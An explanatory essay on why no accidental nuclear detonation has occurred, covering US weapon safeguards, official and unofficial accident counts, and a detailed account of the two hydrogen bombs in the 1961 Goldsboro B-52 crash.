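# What Zero Accidental Nuclear Detonations Show About the Reliability of Safeguards

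## Nuclear weapons, their safeguards, and the question the record raises

Nuclear weapons release energy, called nuclear yield, through a chain reaction in uranium or plutonium. Since 1945, countries have built tens of thousands of these weapons, stored them, flown them and kept them on alert. Weapons have burned on runways, fallen out of aircraft, broken up in crashes and sunk in the sea. No known accident has produced a nuclear yield. Most designs also contain conventional high explosive, which detonated in several accidents, digging craters and scattering debris without setting off a nuclear explosion.

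The US Defense Department has made this claim in writing more than once. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a teaching text by Reese that the Defense Nuclear Agency issued in March 1986, says the United States "has never had an inadvertent nuclear detonation, even a partial one", despite very severe stresses on the weapons. Reese drew on the department's own summaries of 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, which the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) includes with a commentary. A damaged weapon could in principle detonate partially, releasing a small fraction of its designed nuclear energy, and the department says this has not happened either.

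Its statement covers only American weapons. Elise Rowan made the same claim about nuclear warheads in general in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015), *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*. In November 2022, the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that obtains declassified documents, still knew of no accidental nuclear detonation.

### From electric power to nuclear yield

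A conventional explosive goes off because of its chemistry. The nuclear material in a weapon has to be brought to an explosion by a machine, and the machine has to work almost perfectly. In the usual design, implosion, a core of plutonium or enriched uranium sits at the centre of a sphere of high explosive, with detonators spread over the surface. Four things then have to happen in order:

1. Electric power from a battery or generator reaches the weapon's firing circuit.
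2. The firing circuit sends current to all the detonators, which fire at the same instant.
3. The high explosive detonates from many points at once, and the resulting shock wave squeezes the core evenly from every side.
4. The compressed core becomes supercritical, meaning that the chain reaction sustains itself and grows. In a hydrogen bomb this first nuclear explosion ignites a second stage.

The Hiroshima bomb worked differently: a propellant charge drove its nuclear components together, with no sphere of high explosive.

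Many safeguards on nuclear weapons are electrical because the detonators are. William Stevens, an engineer who worked on weapon safety for three decades at Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and mechanical parts, explained this with a plumbing analogy in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). Designers of conventional bombs leave a gap in the explosive chain, like two lengths of water pipe that nobody has joined. In a nuclear weapon, the pipe is already joined and a closed valve holds back the water. The wartime designers at Los Alamos chose electrical detonators, which moved the gap to the power supply, so the danger in an accident is stray current.

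### Where each safeguard breaks the sequence

The most drastic safeguard is to keep the core out of the bomb. Without the core, the high explosive has nothing to compress, so the bomb can't produce a nuclear detonation no matter how many switches fail.

With the core in place, the next safeguard is in the power supply. Safing pins keep part of a weapon from working until they are pulled out. On the Mark 39 hydrogen bomb, they sat in the generator that supplied the weapon's electricity, and cords called lanyards pulled them out as the bomb left the aircraft.

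The arm/safe switch is further along the circuit. In the first bombs it was a pair of plugs. A green plug kept the circuits safe, and a crew member swapped it for a red one before release. Later bombs had a small internal motor-driven switch, which opened or closed its contacts when the aircraft supplied 28 volts of direct current. In normal use, that voltage arrived only after the crew had turned a control. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a 2014 paper by Weaver, another Sandia engineer, lists other ways it could arrive, including loose wires or a short circuit in a wrecked aircraft, or a crew member bumping the control or playing with it out of boredom. Later weapons use "strong links", switches that close only on a distinctive pattern of signals that a damaged electrical system is very unlikely to generate.

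Environmental sensors hold other parts of the circuit open until the weapon has experienced conditions like those of real use. Accelerometers respond to the push of a rocket motor or the drag of a parachute, barometric switches to a change in air pressure, and timers to the seconds since release. These sensors are a good defence against a mistake on the ground but a poor one against a bomb that falls from an aircraft by accident, because a deliberate drop and an accidental one create essentially the same environment (Donnell, 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*).

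If fire or impact sets off the high explosive directly, bypassing the electrical system, the remaining safeguard is one-point safety, which means that an explosion starting at a single point causes almost no nuclear yield. US designers came to define "almost none" as a nuclear contribution of no more than four pounds of TNT. Reese presented one-point safety as a feature built into implosion, because a shock wave from one side blows the device apart before it can compress the core evenly. But Stevens reported that later calculations at Los Alamos indicated that some bombs of the Mark 4 type, which entered the stockpile in 1949, would have had a considerably higher chance of a nuclear yield from such an explosion than the rules now allow. One-point safety also assumes that an accident will start the detonation in only one place. Specialists agreed that the chance of two or more starting points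 was small enough to disregard.

Human procedures supplement this hardware. The best known is the two-man rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon. Others include staff screening, checklists, and aircraft switches that require a second crew member's consent. Procedures can also fail. In 1952 or 1953 Stevens, then an Army officer, watched a simulated final test on a training warhead. A technician saw a reading that meant battery power was present too early, and he took the obvious step of pulling out the red arming plug. Removing it upset the voltage on a vacuum tube in the firing circuit, which fired the detonator wires. Stevens wrote that with a real warhead, hundreds of pounds of high explosive would have gone off and killed the crew.

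### Always and never

It would be easy to make a bomb that never explodes, but its owners also want it to explode every time they order it to. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) traces both demands to deterrence: governments want no accidental or unauthorised use, yet they believe that a deterrent is credible only if they can always launch, even under surprise attack. Scott Sagan, who studies accidents in nuclear organisations, wrote that the US commands in charge of the weapons "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

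An example with made-up numbers shows the engineering trade-off between preventing accidents and working on command. Suppose a switch sticks open on 1 real order in 100 and closes by mistake in 1 accident in 100. If two such switches are wired in series, current has to pass through both. The chance that both close by mistake in an accident is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one sticks on a real order rises to about 2 in 100. If they are wired in parallel, either switch can complete the circuit, so the chance of failure on a real order falls to 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a mistaken closure rises to about 2 in 100. These figures assume that the switches fail independently. A fire that melts the insulation around both switches can close both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, so the real chance of both closing in an accident could be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

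In the early years designers strongly favoured "always". Stevens recalled that fissile material was so scarce that Los Alamos wanted fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses. To meet that goal with parts that included clock timers made for household ovens, designers duplicated components, down to the two wires in each detonator. The goal later eased to about one failure in 100.

The services still resisted additions that might stop a weapon from working. Weaver noted that when Sandia proposed environmental sensors for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that one more switch would reduce reliability. Some Sandia staff had nicknamed the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The Navy long insisted on a removable part that a local commander could hold until the weapon was needed, but then found the delay this caused intolerable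 for missiles on submarines.

In February 1959, General Thomas Power, who commanded the US strategic bomber force, asked for "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. In his letter, published in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), he called an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and complained about the lanyards that pulled the safing pins. A Sandia study from the same month came to a similar view. Its main author, Carl Carlson, thought that useful weapons could not be absolutely safe and that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

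### From capsules to sealed pits

Until the mid-1950s, American bombs were capsule weapons, whose core, or capsule, stayed outside the bomb until crews prepared it for use. Civilian custodians from the Atomic Energy Commission held the capsules, and on some bombs a crew member inserted the core by hand in the bomb bay after take-off, which took about half an hour. Stevens called this control "absolute, not probabilistic" for every situation except deliberate, unauthorised human action. The batteries also gave some protection. They held a charge for less than a month, so crews installed them only when preparing for a strike, and a bomb in storage had no power of its own.

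An accident at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico shows how keeping the nuclear capsule separate from the bomb could prevent a nuclear detonation. In May 1957, as a B-36 bomber was coming in to land, someone was removing the locking pin from the bomb's release mechanism, which was standard practice at the time so that the crew could jettison the weapon in an emergency. The bomb fell, took the bay doors with it and hit the ground, where its high explosive detonated and left a crater about 25 feet across and 12 feet deep. The capsule was on the aircraft but outside the bomb. According to the Defense Department's summary, a nuclear detonation was not possible.

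Designers gave up the separation between core and explosive in stages. Some later bombs carried the core on motor-driven screws that could push it into place in flight, which was quicker but slightly less safe. Designers also put more fissile material in the bomb, closer to the explosive, and in at least one design they filled the hollow centre with inert material that the crew removed only after take-off. Sealed-pit weapons, introduced in the later 1950s, left the factory with the core permanently inside the high explosive. They used scarce fissile material more efficiently, needed less maintenance and, above all, were ready at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted part of the bomber force on continual alert, "fully armed and ready".

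The change to sealed-pit weapons made accidents potentially more dangerous. When a crash set off the high explosive in a capsule weapon, the result was a large conventional explosion with some natural uranium in it. In a sealed-pit weapon, the same crash could spread plutonium over the countryside, or cause a nuclear yield if the design was not one-point safe. If damage sent current through the firing circuit in the right way, the detonators would fire together and cause a full nuclear explosion. Preventing this now depended largely on pins, switches and sensors. The electrical system had never been needed for this in peacetime, and according to Donnell, much of the early confidence in it rested on assumptions without a technical basis. For example, designers assumed that soldered joints would open in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud, but some short circuits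 led to further faults and a more dangerous state.

### Two readings of the record

Senior officers were reassuring about the new weapons from the start. In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs described the risk of an inadvertent detonation as a "negligible factor", because a weapon could not go off unless four separate control mechanisms operated. That August a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". If these assessments were right, decades without an accidental nuclear detonation are what good engineering should produce. Reese credited safety devices with preventing weapons from arming in two of the worst bomber crashes.

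Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary from 1961, concluded from one of those crashes that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". The National Security Archive likewise wrote that the world "has been lucky". Safeguards can also explain some escapes and luck others. In The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe*, Stephen Schwartz, a specialist on American nuclear weapons programmes, credited good engineering or sensible decisions for most of the escapes and "sheer luck" for one, a bomber fire in September 1980.

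"Luck" needs a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, or it will cover every accident that ended well. An outcome was lucky to the extent that it depended on a circumstance that no safeguard existed to secure. If a switch stayed open in a crash because engineers had built it to withstand crashes, the outcome was due to engineering. If it stayed open only because two torn wires happened to lie an inch apart instead of touching, the outcome was lucky. Many cases will be mixed, such as a switch that held in a fire hotter than any it had been tested in.

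The record of zero accidental detonations does little to distinguish reliable safeguards from good luck, since either could have produced it. Near misses are ambiguous too. Discussing false alarms of missile attack, the Hudson Institute borrows Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls": an alarm that officers recognise as false may mean that the system catches its errors, or that it keeps coming close to disaster. A bomb that fell and did not explode is ambiguous in the same way.

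Wreckage from accidents provides more evidence about whether engineering or luck explains the record. If engineering does, investigators should usually have found several safeguards intact, with the decisive one working as designed in conditions its designers had planned for. Signs of luck would include several safeguards lost to a single cause, a last barrier of a type that had failed on other occasions, or an outcome that a change of wind could have reversed. Engineers can also burn or crush the same model of switch in a laboratory to see whether it stays open.

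We also need to know how often accidents tested each safeguard. Weaver reported that when Sandia's safety engineers took up the question in the late 1960s, they found that too few weapons had been in accidents to support a statistical conclusion. Fewer still tested any one safety device. For example, a bomb that burned with its capsule in another part of the aircraft tested the practice of keeping the core apart, but not whether an arm/safe switch would have prevented a nuclear yield in a weapon with its core inside.

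## How many accidents there were, and how many could have caused a nuclear explosion

Published counts of American nuclear weapon accidents range from 13 broken arrows, the military's term for serious accidents, to at least 1,200 weapons in accidents and lesser incidents. These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because some are counts of accidents and others are counts of weapons, and one accident can involve several weapons. The compilers also disagreed about how much damage makes an event an accident. None of them set out to collect the events that came closest to a nuclear explosion, which matter most for judging the safeguards.

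### The official list, from 13 to 32

In the late 1960s the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had an official list of 13 broken arrows. Maggelet and Oskins, who have written books based on declassified accident reports, say in *How Many Broken Arrows?* (2014) that the published list then grew from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980.

Very little of this growth came from new accidents. Of the final 32, all but one had happened by the spring of 1968. The exception was an explosion in a missile silo at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, and according to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog, that explosion was the reason the department prepared the list. Researchers from the Defense and Energy Departments went through the old records in December 1980 and January 1981 and judged each event by the definition then in force. It counts as an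 accident any unexpected event involving a nuclear weapon, or components of one, that results in:

- an accidental or unauthorised launch, firing or use that could create a risk of war;
- a nuclear detonation;
- the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon or a radioactive component;
- radioactive contamination;
- theft, seizure or loss, including deliberate jettisoning;
- a public hazard, "actual or implied".

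Most of these are harms or losses that somebody could see afterwards. It counts as an accident if a bomber crew drops a bomb without a core into the sea to save the aircraft, but a bomb's firing circuit charging by mistake on the ground counts only if an official decides that the public was in danger.

Some cases were hard for the researchers to classify. In January 1966 a nuclear warhead came off a Terrier missile aboard the frigate USS Luce, fell about eight feet and was dented. The department had included this on its 1968 list, but the researchers reclassified it as a "significant incident", a lesser category. They also removed a supposed 1963 missile fire at Moses Lake, Washington, after finding that only a small retrorocket had fired and that the warhead was unharmed.

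They thought the result was complete, but acknowledged that uneven reporting in the early years might have hidden an accident. The summaries contain mistakes. In the first entry, an abandoned B-36 bomber crashes on Vancouver Island, but Maggelet and Oskins put the wreck on a mountain in mainland British Columbia, 200 miles from where the crew bailed out. In one version of the list, a Navy aircraft ditches in Puget Sound in 1959; in the version Reese published, it crashes about 100 miles out in the Pacific. The department also assures readers in its introduction that nuclear weapons never travel on training flights, but the third entry is a B-50 on a training mission in 1950 that flew into the ground in Ohio with a bomb aboard, killing all 16 men. These errors don't change whether a nuclear yield was possible, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on phrases such as "relatively intact"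 in descriptions of damaged bombs.

### Why Maggelet and Oskins count about 66

Maggelet and Oskins count about 66 American accidents. They read hundreds of incident reports and used the department's 1957 definition, which included a note covering accidents that caused "major mechanical damage" to the weapon even if nothing burned, exploded or leaked. Many bombs that fell out of aircraft or off handling equipment meet that definition. A fall could damage the sphere of high explosive or the mechanism that pushed the core into place, and the weapon then had to go back to the factory.

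Their table of additional accidents has 28 entries. Twelve involve weapons that fell or that crews released or jettisoned. Two are lightning strikes on missiles, two are floods, and one involves the Terrier warhead on the Luce. Outside the table, they objected that the official list omits four accidents during launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, at least two of which the department had announced to the press at the time. Adding the 28 and these four to the official 32 makes 64. Counting two test devices that failed to explode and then sat underground in Nevada for years would bring the total to 66.

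Many of the added entries contain little detail. Some have only a range of dates, such as 1951–1962, and for one both the weapon and the place are unknown. That makes it impossible to sort all 66 entries by whether the weapon had its core inside.

Some older evidence supports a total well above 32. The Center for Defense Information quoted a Newsweek report that President Kennedy, soon after taking office in January 1961, heard of more than 60 accidents since the Second World War. These included two accidental launches of anti-aircraft missiles with nuclear warheads. The official list has only 21 accidents up to the end of January 1961 and includes neither launch. Kennedy's informants presumably used a wider definition, but accidental launches are hard to dismiss as minor.

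### Counting weapons instead of accidents

A study that Sandia ordered, whose report was finished in 1970, found that at least 1,200 nuclear weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. Eric Schlosser, an investigative journalist, published the number in his 2013 book *Command and Control*, and Nextgov's *Q&A* with him contrasts it with the Pentagon's 32. The contrast is a little unfair, since the 1,200 are weapons and the 32 are accidents, and one accident can involve several weapons. In July 1956, for example, a B-47 slid off a runway at Lakenheath in England and crashed into a storage building with three Mark 6 bombs inside. A nuclear yield was impossible because there were no cores in the building.

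The gap is still large when both counts are of weapons. The official summaries cover roughly 45 weapons over the same 18 years, excluding loose components, while Sandia's count is 1,200. So well over a thousand of the weapons Sandia counted must have been in events that the department did not class as accidents.

A military document gives an idea of what many of the lesser events were like. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a technical letter from October 1967 that went online in 2023, collected reports from the armed services, civilian organisations and contractors for the use of commanders. Schlosser, who obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act request, told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, that it lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967. He described some as mundane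 and trivial and others as "really serious". Nextgov gives several of his examples:

- A fighter released a Genie missile by mistake, and it dropped onto a weapon trailer.
- An aircraft carrier's elevator crushed a missile.
- Corrosion set off explosive bolts on a Jupiter missile and blew the warhead off.
- Smoke poured from the warhead of a Nike missile after a short circuit.

Robert Peurifoy and Stevens, the leading safety engineers at Sandia, had not seen this document or heard of many of the events in it until Schlosser showed it to them. For years, then, the engineers responsible for finding weaknesses in the safeguards were missing much of the evidence. More reports would not necessarily have given them good statistics, because a bomb that falls off a trailer in its crate is poor evidence about what its arming switch would do in a burning aircraft. This may be why Sandia's engineers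 knew of 1,200 weapons in accidents and incidents but still thought the record too limited for a statistical conclusion.

### Two bombs without cores: Kirtland and Mars Bluff

Two accidents less than a year apart show how violent an accident could be without testing any electrical safeguard against a nuclear yield.

The B-36 was flying at 1,700 feet when it lost its bomb near Kirtland in May 1957. The bomb's parachutes opened, but apparently too low to slow it fully. It landed a third of a mile from the boundary of Sandia Base, and its high explosive went off and threw fragments as far as a mile. The survey team found a trace of radioactivity at the lip of the crater and none beyond it.

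The following March, a B-47 took off from Hunter Air Force Base in Georgia for an overseas base. Just after it levelled off at 15,000 feet, its bomb fell out by accident. The bomb landed in Walter Gregg's garden at Mars Bluff, near Florence, South Carolina, and its high explosive detonated. According to the Center for Defense Information, the explosion left a crater at least 60 feet wide and 25 feet deep, virtually destroyed the Greggs' house and damaged five other houses and a church. Gregg and five members of his family had minor injuries. The Air Force later paid them $54,000. There was no capsule in the bomb or anywhere on the aircraft.

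Reese traced both accidents to the bomb racks of the time. Once the crew had taken out the locking pins, a single failure in the rack could drop the bomb. After Mars Bluff the Air Force ordered its crews to lock bombs in. The Center for Defense Information pointed out that this made accidental drops less likely, but a crashing aircraft was more likely to still be carrying its bomb. Later racks had a lock that worked from the cockpit. It stayed locked if it failed and, in aircraft with more than one crew member, took two people to open.

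The accidents showed that the racks could fail and that the high explosive in these bombs could detonate on hitting the ground. They gave no evidence about how well the arm/safe switch and the rest of the electrical system worked. If the impact at Mars Bluff had sent current to every detonator at once, the high explosive would have detonated evenly around an empty centre and still destroyed the Greggs' house. There would have been a conventional explosion whether the electrical system worked perfectly or failed completely. Nobody could check the switches in the Kirtland bomb afterwards, because the explosion had destroyed it.

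Both accidents count as successes for capsule weapons, but the margin was smaller at Kirtland, where the core was on the same aircraft and safety depended on nobody having inserted it.

### Sorting the 32 accidents

The Defense Department's summaries usually mention when a weapon had no core, so the official accidents can be roughly sorted by whether a core was present.

In 16 of the accidents, the core was missing or outside the weapon. Schlosser told Drollette that 16 could not have led to a nuclear detonation. The 16 without a core in the weapon include every accident on the list from 1950 to the end of 1957. In one, a B-47 vanished over the Mediterranean in March 1956 with two nuclear capsules in carrying cases and no bomb. In a later one, 123,000 pounds of high explosive from obsolete weapons went off at Medina Base in Texas in 1963, but the weapons' nuclear components were elsewhere.

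In 15 accidents the weapons were presumably complete, and given the dates, most or all would have been sealed-pit weapons. The summaries rarely state that a core was present, so for most of the 15 the evidence is the date and the lack of any remark that the core was somewhere else. For one of the 15, in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, the department wrote only that the details remained classified. The Center for Defense Information suspected that this was the loss of the submarine USS Scorpion, which sank with two nuclear torpedoes, and Maggelet and Oskins reported that the Navy confirmed some details in 1993.

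It is unclear whether the one remaining accident could have caused a nuclear explosion. In January 1958 a B-47 was practising a take-off at an overseas base, possibly Sidi Slimane in Morocco, when a wheel casting broke and a fuel tank ruptured. Firefighters fought the blaze for ten minutes, the limit under their rules for that weapon's high explosive, and then left. The aircraft burned for seven hours. The bomb was in "strike configuration", which suggests that its core was in place or ready to go in, but the summary doesn't have enough detail to confirm this.

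| | High explosive detonated | Weapon burned, no detonation reported | Neither, or unclear | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core absent or outside the weapon | 8 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Unclear whether the core was inside | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weapon presumably complete | 2 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 14 | 32 |

The totals for fire and explosion could change by one or two. According to the department's summary, fire destroyed all four bombs in the 1968 crash at Thule, Greenland, but the Center for Defense Information reported that their high explosive was believed to have detonated. If it did, there were three detonations with complete weapons instead of two. Two fires in the "neither, or unclear" column may also have burned parts of weapons.

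Most of the high-explosive detonations happened in weapons without nuclear cores. The two definite exceptions are the crash of a B-47 at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas in November 1958 and the collision over Palomares, Spain, in 1966. The official record of no accidental nuclear explosions therefore includes only two or three accidents in which high explosive detonated around a nuclear core, the situation in which one-point safety matters most.

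Some accidents in these classes also involved lost weapons. In five accidents, seven whole weapons were lost at sea and never recovered: two bombs in July 1957, one each in 1958, 1959 and 1965, and the Scorpion's two torpedoes. Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* puts the number at six. The two capsules from 1956 and part of a bomb from the 1961 Goldsboro crash are also missing. Only the 1965 bomb and the torpedoes were presumably complete. No nuclear explosion followed, but nobody could examine the switches to find out how close any of these weapons came to one.

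The 15 accidents with complete weapons involved about 30 weapons. The exact number depends partly on how many were aboard a B-58 that slid off an icy taxiway and burned at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana in December 1964. The Center for Defense Information's copy of the summary lists five, Reese's copy lists one, and Stevens remembered four.

A complete weapon could produce a nuclear yield, but some of the weapons in these accidents were much further from doing so than others. In January 1964 turbulence broke up a B-52 near Cumberland, Maryland. Its two bombs had no electrical connection to the aircraft, and their switches were set to "safe". The department described them as relatively intact, but Stevens, whose colleague Dan Buchly went to the site, recalled that both had broken apart on impact. He also recalled that Buchly was anxious about moving them before anyone knew their condition.

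In December 1964, two airmen were repairing the security system at a Minuteman missile silo at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota when a retrorocket fired, causing the warhead section to fall about 75 feet to the silo floor. The impact tore off the unit containing the batteries, leaving the warhead without power. The department credited the safety devices, which had not detected the sequence of events required for arming. The devices did stay open, but with the batteries gone, they had no current to block. Ellsworth therefore counts as an accident with a complete weapon, but only as a weak test of its electrical safeguards.

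Fifteen is a reasonable count of the accidents on the official list that could in principle have produced a nuclear yield, or 16 if the B-47 accident of January 1958 is included. Fewer of these put real stress on the switches.

### Dangerous events that are not on the list

The official list also leaves out events in which a nuclear yield was possible. It includes a January 1959 fire on an F-100 fighter on alert at a Pacific base. When the pilot pressed the starter button, the external fuel tanks dropped off and caught fire. The aircraft was carrying a bomb, but the bomb's nuclear capsule was not nearby. The list omits a much more dangerous fire two years later, which Schlosser described to Drollette. It started in much the same way on an F-100 at Lakenheath, but the flames engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb, and firefighters put them out before the bomb's high explosive could detonate.

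Schlosser's explanation is that accidents abroad were easier to hide, and he said both governments had denied this one. Secrecy may well be the reason, but location alone can't explain it, because the list includes the Pacific fire and several other accidents at foreign bases, though it doesn't always name the place.

The definition also excludes other events. According to a document that Schlosser obtained, a crew unloaded a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 bomb from a Navy aircraft in the spring of 1960 while the bomb was armed and its X-unit was charged. The X-unit stores the electricity that fires the detonators, so the bomb had already completed most of the steps from battery power to a nuclear explosion. The physicist Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, told Schlosser that he had watched handlers at a NATO base the same year pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 as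 they unloaded it, which started the arming sequence. Agnew was recalling this decades later, and people rarely wrote such mistakes down. Events like these are still more direct evidence about electrical safeguards than most of the crashes on the official list. Stevens gave another example from 1962, when four hydrogen bombs were found with their switches in the armed position, which the department did not consider an accident under its definition.

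Some unlisted reports are weaker. Arms Control Wonk (2011), an arms control blog, includes a B-52 that reportedly broke up near Monticello, Utah, in January 1961 with one or more nuclear weapons aboard. The bomber was on a routine training mission, so if the department's rule against carrying weapons on such flights was followed that day, it had no nuclear weapons aboard.

Schlosser thinks there were hundreds of serious incidents, "if not thousands", and that nobody can know the true number. A higher number would not by itself make the safeguards look worse, because none of the incidents produced a nuclear yield, and for most of them no public account explains which safeguards failed and which held.

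Almost no comparable figures are available for other countries. Maggelet and Oskins counted no accidents with British weapons and six in the former Soviet Union, four of them on submarines. There is no worldwide count of accidents to compare with the zero detonations, and Schlosser said of the worldwide number that "we have no idea". A full-scale accidental explosion would have been hard to conceal anywhere, so it is fairly safe to say that none has happened, but a very small nuclear yield at a closed Soviet or Chinese site might have stayed secret.

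## The arming switch: Goldsboro in 1961 and four bombs found armed in 1962

In January 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of the sequence that leads to a nuclear explosion, but its arm/safe switch was at "safe". The crash is one of the few accidents in which engineers could recover that switch from a complete hydrogen bomb and see whether it had stayed open. The following year, handlers at an overseas base unloaded a package of four hydrogen bombs and found all four switches at "arm", although no crew had armed them.

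### Estimates from before the accidents

Both events involved sealed-pit weapons, whose risks officials had assessed only a few years earlier. President Eisenhower heard in August 1958 that the probability of an inadvertent detonation approached zero for weapons "with proper safety controls", but a weapon may no longer have those controls when its aircraft breaks up.

In a Sandia study of February 1959, Carl Carlson put the chance of a spontaneous nuclear detonation, leaving out human error, at one in a hundred million, according to the National Security Archive, which published the study. The Archive's summary gives no unit. If Carlson meant the chance per weapon per year, an arsenal of 10,000 weapons would have had one such detonation about every 10,000 years. No realistic amount of experience could have confirmed so low a figure. He treated other dangers separately, including the launch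 of an armed bomb or missile and the actions of an "overzealous" officer. The armed services had also been reluctant to give him their accident data.

Carlson also looked at how easily people could arm a bomb. Nearly all American nuclear bombers had a control box, the T-249, which a crew member used to monitor the bomb and to send the 28 volts that turned its arm/safe switch. The Air Force planned to keep the box locked. Another idea was a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. According to the National Security Archive (2022), safety experts thought it was "too easy to arm a bomb" with the T-249 alone. They wanted a readiness switch, the T-380, elsewhere in the cockpit, so that a second crew member would have to agree.

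Several accounts of Goldsboro, including the Archive's own, confuse the T-249 with the arm/safe switch. The T-249 was in the aircraft and sent a voltage along a wire to turn the arm/safe switch in the bomb. If 28 volts reached that wire from another source, the switch in the bomb could turn to "arm" while the T-249 and the T-380 both stayed at "safe".

### The break-up over North Carolina

Sandia sent an engineer, H. D. Bickelman, to the crash site with colleagues from Los Alamos and the Atomic Energy Commission. According to his *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961), the B-52 was on airborne alert, refuelling over the Atlantic, when the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. Controllers told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel. The leak then became a major rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000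 pounds of fuel in about two minutes.

The pilot still had full control, so the controllers brought him in over land. He was testing how the aircraft handled at about 10,000 feet, a normal precaution before an emergency landing, when he lost control and ordered the crew out. Five of the eight men survived. They reported that both bombs were still aboard when they left, with all the switches in their normal safe positions.

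The safety rules for airborne alert required a sealed lock on each bomb rack, seals holding the T-249 and T-380 at "safe", and safing pins in the bombs' arming rods. But the aircraft broke up, and locking a bomb to its rack could do little to keep it aboard if the rack separated from the aircraft. Searchers found one rack essentially intact, with a large piece of the aircraft still attached to it.

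### How a Mark 39 was supposed to fire

The bombs were Mark 39 Mod 2 weapons, each with a yield of nearly four megatons. In a deliberate attack, the sequence ran as follows:

1. The pilot set the T-380, and the navigator used the T-249 to turn the bomb's arm/safe switch to "arm". The crew pulled out the safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit.
2. As the bomb left the aircraft, the arming rods pulled out of it and operated the Bisch generator, which produced a single electrical pulse. The pulse fired a low-voltage battery and started a timer.
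3. When the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed. Current from the low-voltage battery could then flow through the arm/safe switch to the high-voltage safing switch and turn that to "arm" as well.
4. After 42 seconds, the timer fired a high-voltage battery. Its current passed through the high-voltage safing switch and charged the X-unit, which stored the energy for the detonators.
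5. The bomb hit the ground, which crushed a switch in its nose and released the energy in the X-unit to the detonators.

During the fall, the bomb's own battery would turn the high-voltage safing switch, but only if the arm/safe switch was closed and let the current through. If the arm/safe switch was open, both switches stayed at "safe".

### Bomb 1: everything but the switch

The bomb that investigators called Bomb 1 came down under its parachute about a mile from the main wreckage. It landed upright, with its nose about 18 inches into the clay and the parachute hanging in nearby trees.

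The break-up had pulled out the bomb's safing pins. These pins came out only when pulled sideways, so a bomb that simply dropped out of an intact aircraft would have kept them. Bickelman thought the forces of the break-up had pulled the lanyard that connected the pins to the cockpit. The pin holes were undamaged, which meant the pins had slid out much as if the crew had pulled them.

After that, the bomb behaved as it would have in an attack. The arming rods came out, the generator worked and the low-voltage battery fired. The timer ran to the end and the high-voltage battery fired. All the contacts of the pressure switch had closed. But the arm/safe switch and the high-voltage safing switch were both at "safe". The X-unit was uncharged, and the tritium gas that would have boosted the explosion was still in its reservoir. Bickelman concluded that the bomb had gone through a normal sequence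 and that the arm/safe switch had prevented a detonation.

An Air Force disposal team had taken Bomb 1 apart before he arrived, so he didn't see the switch in place, but the other parts support his conclusion. The low-voltage battery had fired and the pressure switch had closed, so a closed arm/safe switch would have let current reach the high-voltage safing switch. The safing switch hadn't turned, which is good evidence that the arm/safe switch stayed open all the way down.

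The T-249 was in the navigator's compartment, which had burned severely. Searchers found some pieces of it, but not enough to determine its setting. Bickelman inferred from the condition of the bombs that both aircraft controls, the T-249 and the T-380, had been at "safe". The National Security Archive writes that the T-249 held, although nobody could read the switch's position after the crash.

### Bomb 2: an armed indicator and broken contacts

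Bomb 2 fell without a parachute and buried itself. The people at the site saw a crater five feet deep and nine feet wide and assumed that the high explosive had gone off. A defence official told Congress this on the day of the accident and corrected it two days later, according to *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*. The diggers eventually recovered the high explosive in pieces and the nuclear core intact, but a 1987 Sandia safety review still said that Bomb 2's high explosive had detonated.

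This bomb had also lost its safing pins, and its low-voltage battery had fired. Its timer had run for 12 to 15 seconds when impact stopped it. Bickelman estimated from that time that the bomb had separated from its rack at only 2,000 or 3,000 feet. The high-voltage battery never fired because the timer hadn't run long enough to trigger it. The devices that should have deployed the parachute had operated, and at the time of his report nobody knew why the parachute had stayed packed.

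When engineers recovered the arm/safe switch, its indicator pointed to "arm". They took it apart and found that the impact had wrecked the inside and separated the rotating contacts from the shaft that turned them. The electrical path was still open, and Bickelman thought the contacts had never reached the armed position.

| Part | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Out | Out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
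| Parachute | Open | Still packed |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped after 12–15 seconds |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| High-voltage safing switch | At "safe" | Destroyed on impact |
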